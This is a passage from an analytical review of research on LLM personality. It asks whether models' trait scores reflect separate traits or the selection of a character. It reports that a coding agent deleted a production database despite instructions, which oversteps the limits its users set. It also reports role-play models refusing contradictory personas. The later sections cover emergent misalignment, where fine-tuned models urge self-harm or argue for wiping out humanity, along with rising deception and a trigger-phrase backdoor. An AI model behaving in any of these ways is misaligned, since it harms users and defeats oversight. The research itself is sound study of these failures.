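The five factors are real regularities in how these models describe themselves, but they are evidence of separate traits only if they also predict how the models behave. A model with a guarded disposition, for example, should be more cautious when it answers users.

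Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models to present themselves as a helpful assistant without making their behaviour match. This would explain why responsiveness is so broad, but it can't be the whole explanation. If all the models had learned the same self-presentation, they would not differ, and if they had learned it to different degrees, one factor would be enough to describe their differences. The models must therefore have learned somewhat different ways of describing themselves, either from their developers or in some other way.

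Another explanation, compatible with the selection view, is that a questionnaire may bring out a different character from an ordinary request. Contreras also raises the possibility of a "survey-taking" persona. Each character could then have a coherent set of traits, even though scores for one did not predict the behaviour of the other. This would reconcile the selection view with the low correlation between scores and behaviour, but questionnaires would then not be evidence about the character users meet.

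The wording of the items is a simpler possible explanation for the differences in scores. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models gave to ready-made replies to real users' messages. An earlier study had linked these replies to personality traits by asking people how closely each reply matched their own thinking. Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's traits in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.77. The order based on the reply probabilities correlated only 0.26 with one questionnaire and 0.11 with the other.

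Song and colleagues also tested whether a model responds similarly to items about the same trait. In Qwen2.5-72B, the trait that an item was meant to measure accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in questionnaire answers but only 4 per cent of the variation in replies to users, about what chance would produce. They argue that questionnaire items make their subject obvious, so a model can recognise all the items about kindness and answer them consistently. Recognising the items could be enough to create a neat kindness factor.

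But the probabilities are an imperfect measure of behaviour. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces of text, so a longer reply usually gets a lower figure whatever trait it shows. Differences in length and wording could therefore hide some real consistency. The human ratings that Contreras collected don't have this problem, and they also failed to match the self-reports.

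A judge model may share its idea of a good assistant with the model it is judging. In Contreras's data, self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Reply length, formatting and exclamation marks did not account for the link with the judges. The difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant and needs to be replicated, but it is a reason to be careful with studies that rely on judge models alone.

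### Do self-descriptions fit a character?

A self-description can be a poor guide to behaviour and still describe a recognisable character. Prama and colleagues tested this with their 22 models' self-ratings on 464 scales. They took one rating out, predicted it from the other 463, and repeated this for every scale. The predictions relied on how traits go together among 2,000 fictional characters. The consistency index for model i is the correlation between its actual ratings, x_i, and the predicted ones, x̂_i:

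C_i = corr(x_i, x̂_i)

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two scales, "kind" and "respectful", which correlate at 0.8 among the characters. A model rates itself 80 out of 100 for kindness, 30 points above the midpoint. The method divides the correlation by 1.1, a standard adjustment that moves predictions toward the midpoint, so the predicted rating for respect is 50 + 30 × 0.8 / 1.1, or about 72. The closer the model's self-rating for respect is to 72, the better it fits the pattern in fiction.

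The GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models scored between 0.76 and 0.87 on the index. Among models with public parameters, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.77, but the others ranged from −0.03 to 0.49. Llama 4, which scored 0.08, described itself as kind and respectful but also as traitorous and ferocious.

A model that chose the flattering end of every scale would probably get a high index, because good qualities often go together in fiction. A high index therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model answers as one character throughout. To show that it does, researchers would have to remove the general tendency toward flattering answers, then check whether the rest of the profile still fits the character.

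Prama and colleagues also compared the models' self-ratings with well-known failures of AI systems. Nearly all the models rated themselves as knowledgeable and competent. But in Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In April 2026, a company founder reported that a coding agent running on Claude had deleted the firm's entire production database in nine seconds, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

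These cases show that a model can describe itself favourably and still fail seriously. Prama and colleagues collected them from court records and news reports rather than by testing the models, so they do not show how often each of the 22 models fails. It is therefore unknown whether models with a high consistency index behave more like the characters they describe.

### Scoring what agents do

Researchers can avoid self-report by studying records of models at work. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 such records from 80 models. The models were acting as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line. The 12 types of task included software engineering, research and office work.

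A judge model labelled each of the agent's steps, for example as planning or reasoning, and a program counted words of different types in the agent's text. This gave 318 features. Zhao and colleagues adjusted them for the type of task and for the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, then kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models.

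Factor analysis reduced these features to six factors. Two describe actions. *Planful* models keep stating what they will do next, and *deliberate* models analyse what they have just seen before acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most planful model, while GPT-5.1 tended to plan once at the start and then run long batches of commands. The other four factors describe language, and Zhao and colleagues call them *talkative*, *responsible*, *energetic* and *absolutist*.

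These results are better evidence of lasting differences between models than any of the questionnaires, because the differences persist across tasks and do not depend on self-reports. They also confirm the gap that Contreras found. The average absolute correlation between the six factors and the models' self-reported Big Five scores was only 0.11. Energetic language and extraversion, which one might expect to go together, had a correlation of 0.07.

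However, the analysis can't show whether the traits are separate. Zhao and colleagues used varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated by design, and they analysed actions and language separately. Many of the features also overlap. For example, the amounts of planning in the early, middle and late parts of a task count as three features. A model that plans a lot throughout will be high on all three, so a planning factor was almost certain to appear.

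The labels are another weakness. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, agreement with the judge model was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the factor names are also broader than what the factors measure. A "responsible" model is one that uses words such as "we", "please" and "thanks", which it could do while lying about its results. None of the six factors measures honesty or kindness, so even a perfect version of this analysis could not show whether those two traits are correlated.

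### From differences between models to changes within one

Even if the scores measure behaviour accurately, two traits could correlate across models because of how developers work rather than because anything inside a model connects them. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models were more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and used much less of the polite "responsible" language (−0.68). If two otherwise unrelated habits each correlate at 0.6 with release date, they will correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Models from the same developer also share training data and methods, so 25 models provide less evidence than 25 independent cases would.

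Conversely, if every developer selected nearly the same Assistant, the remaining differences between models would come mostly from quirks of training and answering habits, and two traits might not correlate at all across models. A prompt to play a villain could still lower both traits in every model, so a weak correlation between models is compatible with the choice of character strongly affecting both traits within each model.

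Meyer and colleagues tested each model in its default state because that is the state most users meet. This makes sense for comparing products, but one profile per model can't show what happens to the other traits when a prompt or further training changes one of them.

Comparing a base model with its own instruction-tuned version is a better test of whether post-training selects a character, since the two versions share their pretraining. The shift towards desirable traits that Zierahn and colleagues report is therefore more relevant to selection than their correlations across all 244 models. But developers use post-training to instil many desirable traits at once, so when several scores rise together, the comparison can't show which would have risen if the developers had trained only one trait.

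## When one model plays many characters, how do its trait scores correlate?

Researchers can avoid comparing developers by using one model and changing only the prompt. Each prompt describes a different character, the model answers as that character, and the researchers correlate the trait scores across the characters. All the answers come from the same parameters, so differences in release date or training method can't cause the correlations. A fixed answering habit can't cause them either, because it shifts every character's score by about the same amount, but a habit that varies with the character could.

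Having one model play many characters is the most direct way to test the correlations that the selection view predicts, but the results depend heavily on how the prompts describe the characters.

### When the prompt asks for a vice

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRAIT, a test with 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a situation and offers four pieces of advice, two typical of someone high in a trait and two typical of someone low in it. In one question about extraversion, a person walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends spoils the peace. The options include walking alone and inviting a new friend to a mindfulness class.

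Lee and colleagues told models such as GPT-3.5 to act as an agent high or low in one trait. They then correlated the scores for agreeableness and three "dark" traits: Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism (self-importance) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of empathy). The table compares the results with correlations from earlier studies of people.

| Pair of traits | People | Prompted models |
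|---|---|---|
| **Machiavellianism and narcissism** | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| **Machiavellianism and psychopathy** | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| **Narcissism and psychopathy** | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| **Agreeableness and Machiavellianism** | −0.47 | −0.86 |
| **Agreeableness and narcissism** | −0.36 | −0.76 |
| **Agreeableness and psychopathy** | −0.24 | −0.65 |

All six correlations have the same sign in models as in people, but the three dark traits are almost indistinguishable in the models' scores. In a principal component analysis of these correlations, a single dimension accounts for 89 per cent of the variance in models, compared with 52 per cent in people.

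Lee and colleagues suspect that the prompts cause the excess, because they ask for particular traits outright. One way this could happen is that the prompts produce more extreme characters than a sample of ordinary people contains. Suppose Machiavellianism varies k times as much among the characters as among people, while its slope with another trait and the scatter around that slope stay the same. A correlation of r then becomes:

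r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

With a spread 3.2 times as large as among people (k = 3.2), the correlation between agreeableness and Machiavellianism changes from −0.47 to −0.86, as in the table. But the same spread would raise the correlation between Machiavellianism and narcissism only from 0.25 to 0.64. Reaching 0.97 would take a spread 15 times as large as among people, so extreme characters probably aren't the whole explanation.

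On the selection view, a request for high Machiavellianism brings out a villain, and villains tend to be vain and callous as well. But the wording of the request could also raise the three dark trait scores together without any choice of character. A model told to be manipulative may favour any option that exploits someone, and such options can appear in questions about all three traits.

Small changes in a request's wording can change the scores considerably. GPT-4 scored 37, 80 and almost 100 out of 100 in response to three versions of the request for high psychopathy. Correlations based on a few kinds of request may therefore depend as much on the requests as on the model.

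### Characters based on real people

A fairer comparison uses descriptions of real people, so that the model's characters vary as much as people do. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models 816 people's answers to a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and asked them to play each person while answering nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, resilience and self-compassion. The real people had also answered these, so the researchers could compare the correlations in the models' answers with those in the people's answers.

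The human correlations accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlations. But the slope of the model's correlations against the human ones was 1.42, so a correlation of 0.30 among people became roughly 0.43 in the model. Every model in the study had a slope above 1. Shuffling the Big Five items or asking each new question separately hardly changed Gemini's slope, so the stronger correlations don't come from the model keeping its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

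Hsu, Chou and Chen, in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, found the same amplification with other scales. They gave 14 Llama and Qwen models 272 people's answers on one scale and had the models predict the same people's answers on six others.

Liu, Lu and colleagues attribute the amplification to noise in human answers. People misread questions and lose concentration, which weakens the correlations between their scores. Models answer more consistently, with an average reliability of 0.87 compared with 0.75 for people. If every scale had these averages, the difference in noise would multiply correlations by 0.87 / 0.75 = 1.16, well short of 1.42. Hsu and colleagues also found that the models' correlations exceeded the human ones after a correction for measurement error.

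In another check, Liu, Lu and colleagues added random noise to a baseline model's predictions, and the slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because noise lowers a high correlation whatever its cause.

### What the description leaves out

Predictions can also correlate too strongly because they omit everything the prompt doesn't reveal. Suppose neuroticism correlates at 0.5 with both stress and dislike of uncertainty, and nothing else links those two. Among people, stress and dislike of uncertainty then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But a forecaster who knows only each person's neuroticism must predict both from it, so the two predictions correlate perfectly. They may be the best possible predictions, but they leave out the other influences that make some neurotic people more stressed than others.

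The models in these studies were given information about more than one trait, so the effect should be smaller than in this example, but it would still be large enough to matter. If each scale lost 30 per cent of its variance, all of it unrelated to the other scales, every correlation would grow by a factor of 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. Hsu and colleagues found a similar effect in the statistical tool they used to read scores from the models' internal activity, which had a baseline amplification of about 1.3 on artificial data with known correlations.

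Amplified correlations are therefore poor evidence that a model selects characters, since an accurate forecaster with no characters at all would produce them.

The models' written reasoning is more suggestive. Before answering, the models turned the 20 numbers into a short sketch of a person, such as someone sensitive, imaginative and prone to worry. Most of the amplification remained when Liu, Lu and colleagues supplied only this sketch, and the amplification was strongest when they supplied both the sketch and the numbers. The models seem to form an impression of a whole person and answer from that. But the sketch is also a short list of traits, so these results fit the separate-traits view too.

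Research on political opinions shows more clearly that models' answers become too strongly correlated when a description leaves out people's differences. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Simulated members of the same party also differed less from one another than real members did. The excess correlation was largest in the newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, but it answered all of a respondent's questions together, which may have made its answers more consistent.

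A small calculation connects the two findings. Suppose two opinions are unrelated within each party, and the parties differ equally on both. If B is the variance between parties and W the variance within them, the correlation is:

r = B / (B + W)

With B = 0.2 and W = 0.8, r is 0.2. If a model halves the standard deviation within each party, W falls to a quarter, 0.2, and r rises to 0.5. The parties are no further apart than before, so r rises only because the people within each party have become too alike.

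Making the model answer more randomly lowers the correlation again. Adding random variation with a variance of 0.6 to each opinion brings r back to 0.2, but then only 40 per cent of the variance comes from stable differences between people. If everyone answered the same question twice, their two sets of answers would correlate at only 0.4. Bang and colleagues found this problem in their main model, Qwen. When they added variety in the usual ways, such as a higher randomness setting or a longer life story, its answers were only 33 to 59 per cent as repeatable as human answers.

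Bang and colleagues had more success when they described stable differences between the simulated people. They gave each one a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and some issues on which the person disagreed with their party. They also adjusted the answers to match published survey totals. In their first survey, these descriptions and adjustments together lowered the correlations between unrelated issues to about the human level, and the answers were nearly as repeatable as people's. Other kinds of description with the same adjustments produced larger errors at that level of repeatability.

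The same problem could affect trait scores. If a model plays nearly the same cruel person whenever a prompt asks for cruelty, cruelty will correlate too strongly with that person's other traits. Random variation in the wording of answers won't solve this, because it doesn't give a character any lasting individuality. Xiao and colleagues measured features of writing style, such as hedging and emotional words, and found that differences between personas accounted for only about a sixth to a half of the variation, depending on the model, and that the rest was chance.

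### Overlapping questions and stereotyped characters

Questions about different traits in standard questionnaires may also mean nearly the same thing. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 120 items of a Big Five questionnaire, it correctly judged whether each one described a high or a low level of a trait. But it named the right trait for only 55 per cent of them, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. If an item's trait is this hard to identify, a model may give similar answers to items from different scales.

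However, shared meaning doesn't seem to explain all of the amplification. Liu, Lu and colleagues built a simple model that predicted answers from the similarity of the questions, and its slope was lower than every language model's. The comparison is limited because a language model may detect connections in meaning that the simple model misses.

The most important cause for the selection view is stereotyping, where changing one trait brings in a familiar type of person. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models 826 sets of answers to a 24-item personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a person to fit each one. They then changed the answers to the six items that measure psychoticism, a trait that covers hostility and disregard for convention, to give the highest possible score, and left the other 18 answers alone.

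Among the people GPT-4o invented, this raised the share who were non-binary from 29 to 89 per cent and the share with progressive politics from 35 to 98 per cent. The share of Christians fell from 13 per cent to zero. In GPT-3.5, the share of progressives also rose, from 16 to 39 per cent, but the share of non-binary people stayed below 1 per cent. The stereotypes therefore differ even between two models from the same developer.

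Amidei and colleagues asked the models to make up a person's gender, politics and religion, so the models had to base these details on something. A few answers about one trait altered them, which looks like a change of character. But the experiment does not show that a model playing a fully described person would change that person's other traits.

The three causes should leave different patterns in the correlations. If a model omits about the same share of independent variation from every scale, all the correlations grow by the same factor, which is close to what Liu, Lu and colleagues found. Stereotypes should strengthen some correlations far more than others. The TRAIT results look more like this, because the correlation between Machiavellianism and narcissism is the second weakest of the six in people and the strongest in models. Overlapping questions could produce the same uneven pattern,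 so the TRAIT correlations alone can't show that stereotyping is the cause.

### Can models keep traits apart?

Traits can correlate too strongly and still be distinguishable. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75 well-known people, 40 fictional and 35 real. Four models played each person from five kinds of description, from the name alone to a long encyclopedia extract.

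The study scored six narrow traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, by three methods. Each character filled in a questionnaire, chose between courses of action in everyday situations, and answered open questions in its own words. Each course of action had a fixed score, so only the open answers needed a judge model to score them.

Zhang and colleagues then ran 360 tests using the three comparisons that Campbell and Fiske proposed:

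- In 99 per cent of the tests, two measures of the same trait correlated significantly above zero.
- In 79 per cent, they correlated more strongly than measures of different traits taken by different methods.
- In 71 per cent, they correlated more strongly than measures of different traits taken by the same method.

All three conditions held in 68 per cent of the tests. The tests reuse the same 75 characters, so they provide less evidence than 360 independent ones would. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, but creative imagination met the second condition in only 33 per cent of its tests and the third in 18 per cent. One likely reason is that intellectual curiosity, another of the six, belongs to the same broad trait and is hard to tell apart from it.

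The questionnaires also predicted behaviour much better than in Contreras's comparison of default models. Across the 75 characters, self-reports correlated on average at 0.80 with the choices and 0.71 with the open answers. Here the same description influences both the self-report and the behaviour, whereas the default models had no prompt to make them differ.

Serapio-García and colleagues found that how well a model separates traits depends strongly on its training. In the three Llama 2 base models, scores for the same trait on two questionnaires were almost uncorrelated. Among instruction-tuned models, the average correlation ranged from 0.28 in Mistral 7B Instruct to 0.90 in GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B.

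The base models' failure is a problem for the selection view, which holds that the characters come from pretraining. Hsu and colleagues report a similar result from inside the network, where psychological scales were arranged in an organised way in large instruction-tuned models but not in base models. But base models are bad at answering questionnaires, so they may have learned how traits go together in text and still fail to apply this to a numbered rating scale.

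If a model's trait scores pass the Campbell–Fiske tests, its characters differ on more than a single scale from good to bad. That doesn't show that each trait is controlled separately, because choosing among many characters can also produce many factors in the scores.

### Does the model just follow the description?

If a prompt says that someone is rude and hard-working, a model can score low on respect and high on diligence just by following the prompt. These scores would show that the model understood the description but reveal little about how its own dispositions are connected.

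Characters' self-reports match human ratings much better when the prompt states their traits. Zhang and colleagues compared each character's self-report with ratings of that character by visitors to a public website. The correlation was 0.95 when the prompt stated the character's traits, but only about 0.30 when the model had to work from the character's words or a summary of them. Even when the prompt gave only raw dialogue, characters' behaviour correlated at 0.74 with their self-reports. The models apparently inferred a consistent character from limited evidence, though often not quite the right one.

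Trait words aren't necessary for distinguishing traits either. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Campbell–Fiske tests with 200 characters based on ordinary users' conversations with chatbots. None of these descriptions came with a trait profile, although GPT-5.5 wrote some of them and may have used trait words. All three conditions held in 75 per cent of the tests for one collection of conversations and 63 per cent for the other, similar to the earlier results. The prompts in the questionnaire study by Serapio-García and colleagues didn't name traits either.

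Obedience is harder to rule out in a second experiment by Serapio-García and colleagues. Their prompts used 104 adjectives to set one Big Five trait at a time to one of nine levels, and the other traits stayed fairly stable. In one model, the median openness score stayed near 3 out of 5 when the prompts targeted each of the other four traits. Conscientiousness and neuroticism scores moved more when the prompts targeted other traits, but less than when the prompts targeted them directly.

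The effects went beyond questionnaires. When the largest models wrote social media posts as these characters, software that estimates personality from text gave scores that correlated at 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people. But the same adjectives shaped both the posts and the questionnaire answers, so these results may be weaker evidence for separate traits than they seem. Feng and colleagues also found that all six of their traits rose and fell as instructed, but they conclude only that naming a trait reliably triggers the answers associated with it.

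### Characters who break the pattern

If a model followed each trait word separately, it would portray every combination of traits equally well, so combinations that are rare in text are the best test.

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, ran such a test with political and social views. They used American survey data to choose 60 views on which two groups differ strongly, such as liberals and conservatives or men and women. They then asked seven models to write statements for a person with a given group identity and view, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. They used GPT-4 to label whether each statement supported the requested view, and its labels agreed closely with people's.

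The table gives the percentage of statements that supported the requested view, averaged over the seven models.

| Subject | No identity given | Identity that fits the view | Identity that clashes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Politics** | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| **Race** | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| **Gender** | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

Success rates were 9.7 percentage points lower on average for clashing identities than for fitting ones. Fitting identities hardly raised success rates compared with giving no identity, so almost all of the gap comes from clashing identities lowering them. Each view appeared with both identities, so a general reluctance to express certain views can't explain the gap. When the models failed, they sometimes expressed the group's stereotypical view, even though the prompt asked for the opposite.

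The selection view predicts this result, and a model that followed each instruction independently would not show it. But the models still produced about three quarters of the clashing political statements correctly, so unusual combinations were harder to produce but still possible.

The clashing combinations are not especially rare among people, either. In Liu, Diab and Fried's survey data, 44.5 per cent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. The models may therefore reflect a stereotype that is stronger than the real association, perhaps because people write more about typical liberals and conservatives than about mixed ones. The results would fully support the selection view only if the shortfall also grew as combinations became rarer in text.

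Larger models did better in one family but not in the other. Among the Tülu 2 models without preference training, a clashing political identity lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's score by 26 points and the 70-billion version's by 11. In the Llama 2 chat models, both sizes lost about 15 points. GPT-3.5 lost 16.5 points on politics but almost nothing on race and nothing on gender, so the difficulty depends on the subject as well as the model.

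These models are now old, and later work gives examples of the problem but does not repeat the measurement. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports that a model often turns a persona with conflicting views into a consistent one, even after training designed to prevent this. The paper attributes this both to training data full of typical liberals and conservatives and to its own training method, which may penalise contradictions. Only the first explanation supports the selection view.

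Xiao and colleagues describe a more obvious failure, in which a role-playing model refused some personas because their attributes seemed contradictory. Excluding the refused personas, or screening personas for consistency, would make the traits look more closely linked than they should.

Pairing an identity with an opinion is not the same as pairing two personality traits. The nearest equivalent for traits is another experiment by Serapio-García and colleagues, who set all five Big Five traits at once, each to either "extremely high" or "extremely low". They applied the 32 resulting combinations to 50 short self-descriptions. In every model, trait scores could be controlled less well than when only one trait had to change. In the smallest Flan-PaLM model, the gap between the median agreeableness scores for low and high requests shrank from 1.75 points to 0.64. In the strongest models, each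 trait still moved by at least 2.5 of the 4 possible points on average.

This loss of control may have occurred because some of the 32 combinations match no familiar character, or because the models had trouble following five instructions at once. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) notes that combining attributes can produce interactions between them, stable configurations, or a collapse that depends on the task. Serapio-García and colleagues report averages over all the settings of the other four traits, which can't distinguish between the two explanations. But the models' answers are public, so researchers could check whether control was weakest for the combinations that are rarest in text or about equally weak for all 32.

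## When training changes one trait, do the others move with it?

When a prompt describes a character, the model may just be following the description. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because a tester can train a model on one kind of answer and then, without any instructions in the prompt, score traits that the training examples didn't show.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only to write code with security holes. When they asked it about other subjects, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people who needed money, or argued for wiping out humanity. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly far outside that task.

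Most later studies measure emergent misalignment the same way. They ask the model a small set of open-ended questions many times, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers 27, 35 and 27 per cent of the time, respectively, on questions outside those fields.

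This looks like a change of character because security holes and electrocution have little in common except that the same kind of person might wish both on someone. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. The model became more misaligned, although nothing in the examples was harmful. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. If taste and malice were separate dispositions, training one should not change the other. On the selection view, the examples suggest that the speaker isn't the usual Assistant, and some of the other characters it could be are unpleasant.

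The effect is less robust than these examples suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. When a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, most of the apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Answer length is weak evidence of whether the author is malicious, so a theory based on character alone would not have predicted that length would matter.

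### Which behaviours rise together?

A single misalignment rate can't show whether a model has become worse in every way or only in some. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore scored eight behaviours separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, using 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. When testing each fine-tuned model, they left out items on the same subject as its training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these controls hardly changed.

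They measure each change as a share of the room left for it:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60 per cent of cases before training and 76 per cent afterwards, Δ is 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40. The table gives the average Δ over the 13 datasets for four of the models and five of the behaviours.

| Model | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Discrimination | Dangerous content |
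|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ministral 3 14B** | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In Ministral, all the behaviours rose together, but the model also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its extra errors may come from reduced ability. In Gemma 4, deception clearly rose almost alone, although the 0.43 somewhat overstates the rise because the models already scored between 46 and 70 per cent for deception before training. From those starting scores, a shift of 0.43 is a rise of 13 to 23 percentage points.

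If fine-tuning only moves weight from the Assistant to one villain, the selection view predicts a single general factor, so one number would describe the whole change. The usual misalignment rate comes fairly close. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, it correlated at 0.84 with the average shift, but it left about 40 per cent of the variance in the eight-behaviour profiles unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. With sampling noise alone, the largest difference would typically be 0.07.

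The usual rate accounted for more than three quarters of the variance in hostility to humans, hallucination and abuse, but only 43 per cent for sycophancy and 28 per cent for deception. We would expect this pattern if the traits were partly separate, but also if several characters were available, since someone who insults people has no particular reason to flatter them. The comparison is also limited because 1,317 pairs had identical rates, which means dozens of models shared one value. That value was most likely zero, where the eight questions cannot detect any remaining differences between models.

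Two of the datasets each trained one of the eight behaviours directly, and Domingues and colleagues left that behaviour out when averaging the shifts. The other behaviours rose by an average of 0.33 after training on sycophantic answers and 0.31 after training on hallucinated answers, both more than twice the shift from incorrect financial advice. Part of the rise may reflect overlap between the behaviours, since flattery, invention and deception all involve saying false things.

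One model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any trait. The fine-tuning method adjusted only part of this model's unusual architecture and may have had too little effect on it, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that its traits are independent of one another.

The study by Hunter and colleagues trained single traits and scored 24, so it comes closer to a full table of off-target shifts. Agreeableness fell after training for cooperation, which is hard to explain on the selection view because cooperative people in stories are usually agreeable. A defender of that view could answer that the training examples suggested an obedient tool rather than a kind colleague, but would need to show this from the examples.

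### One trait in new places

Researchers use "generalisation" both when a trained trait spreads to new subjects, as truthfulness did in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, and when training one trait also changes others. Only the second kind bears directly on whether traits are separate.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied the first kind. They trained five models to be either unsafe or sycophantic in one field and measured the same trait in others. To compare the rates, they used the probit transform, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes 2. On this scale the points fell close to a straight line:

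z(new field) = α + β · z(trained field)

With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.5 for β, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions would do so for 31 per cent of questions about home repairs. A model that does so for 84 per cent of medical questions would do so for 50 per cent of those about home repairs.

For a given pair of fields, roughly the same line fitted models from different developers, and it held across different learning rates and lengths of training. When Mukherjee and colleagues used four models to predict the fifth, the line typically explained 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy and 67 per cent for unsafe advice. Researchers had already found lines of this kind in ordinary classification tasks, where no character is involved, so a shared line does not by itself show that the models all learned the same reckless character from similar text.

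A second result is harder to explain as a simple choice of character. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers of a network, unsafe advice spread less to other fields than when they trained only the first three. The slope for spread from medicine to home repairs was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three, and it was lower with the last three in all ten pairs of fields. Once a model had learned the unsafe behaviour well, training the late layers led to less unsafe advice in other fields for the same rate of unsafe advice in the trained field.

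Suppose a model can play a careful Assistant, who never gives unsafe advice, and a daredevil, who gives it for 90 per cent of medical questions and 60 per cent of repair questions. As with the shop's chatbot, mixing the two characters ties the rates together, so a model that gives unsafe advice for 45 per cent of medical questions must give it for 30 per cent of repair questions. If late-layer training produces rates of 45 and 15 per cent, no mixture of these two characters can explain them. Either a third character has appeared, who is reckless about medicine but careful about repairs, or training has changed how an existing character behaves. The blend and refinement versions of the selection view allow this, but the fixed-stock version would need the model to have had an unusually wide range of characters already.

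Sycophancy, by contrast, spread almost completely from law to finance, security and sport, whichever layers the training changed. The study scored only the trained trait in each case, so it can't show whether the sycophantic models also became less honest.

### Training on a villain's answers

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning changes an underlying character, and that this explains emergent misalignment better than the spread of errors does. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an "evil", a "sycophantic" or a "hallucinating" assistant, then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on the answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on answers that were merely wrong.

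In one of the evil training answers, the assistant expresses delight at the body's betrayal to a user with a sore ankle and suggests letting the injury fester. Models trained on such answers became far more malicious on unrelated questions, while those trained on wrong answers scored near zero for malice. Training on wrong answers also lowered scores on a broad knowledge test, while training on evil answers hardly lowered them. So the malice did not come from a loss of ability, and the manner of an answer mattered more than its errors. All three trained traits also appeared in fields outside the training data, though evil appeared more weakly than the other two.

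Whether this supports the selection view depends on what happened to the traits that training did not target. In a second experiment, Su and colleagues used 500 training examples with a trigger phrase and bad answers, and 500 with good answers and no trigger phrase. The phrase sharply raised the target trait, while the other traits stayed low.

Evil rose without a rise in flattery or invention, which fits the view that the traits are separate but also fits the selection view. A villain who gloats over an injured ankle doesn't flatter, and the flatterer in the training data praises the user's insight at length but then recommends seeing a doctor. The three traits were therefore almost certain to move separately, whichever view is right. Testing the selection view would have required traits that villains typically have but the examples did not show, such as vanity or a readiness to break promises.

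Su and colleagues also use the word "character" differently, to mean a single lasting disposition such as malice. Their results do show that character in that sense is a latent variable, but someone who believes in separate traits could accept all of them.

### Copying people who resemble the Assistant

*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives stronger evidence that something like a character controls which habits appear. The researchers trained models on thousands of short stories about people, none of which mentioned an AI, and then tested the Assistant in ordinary conversations.

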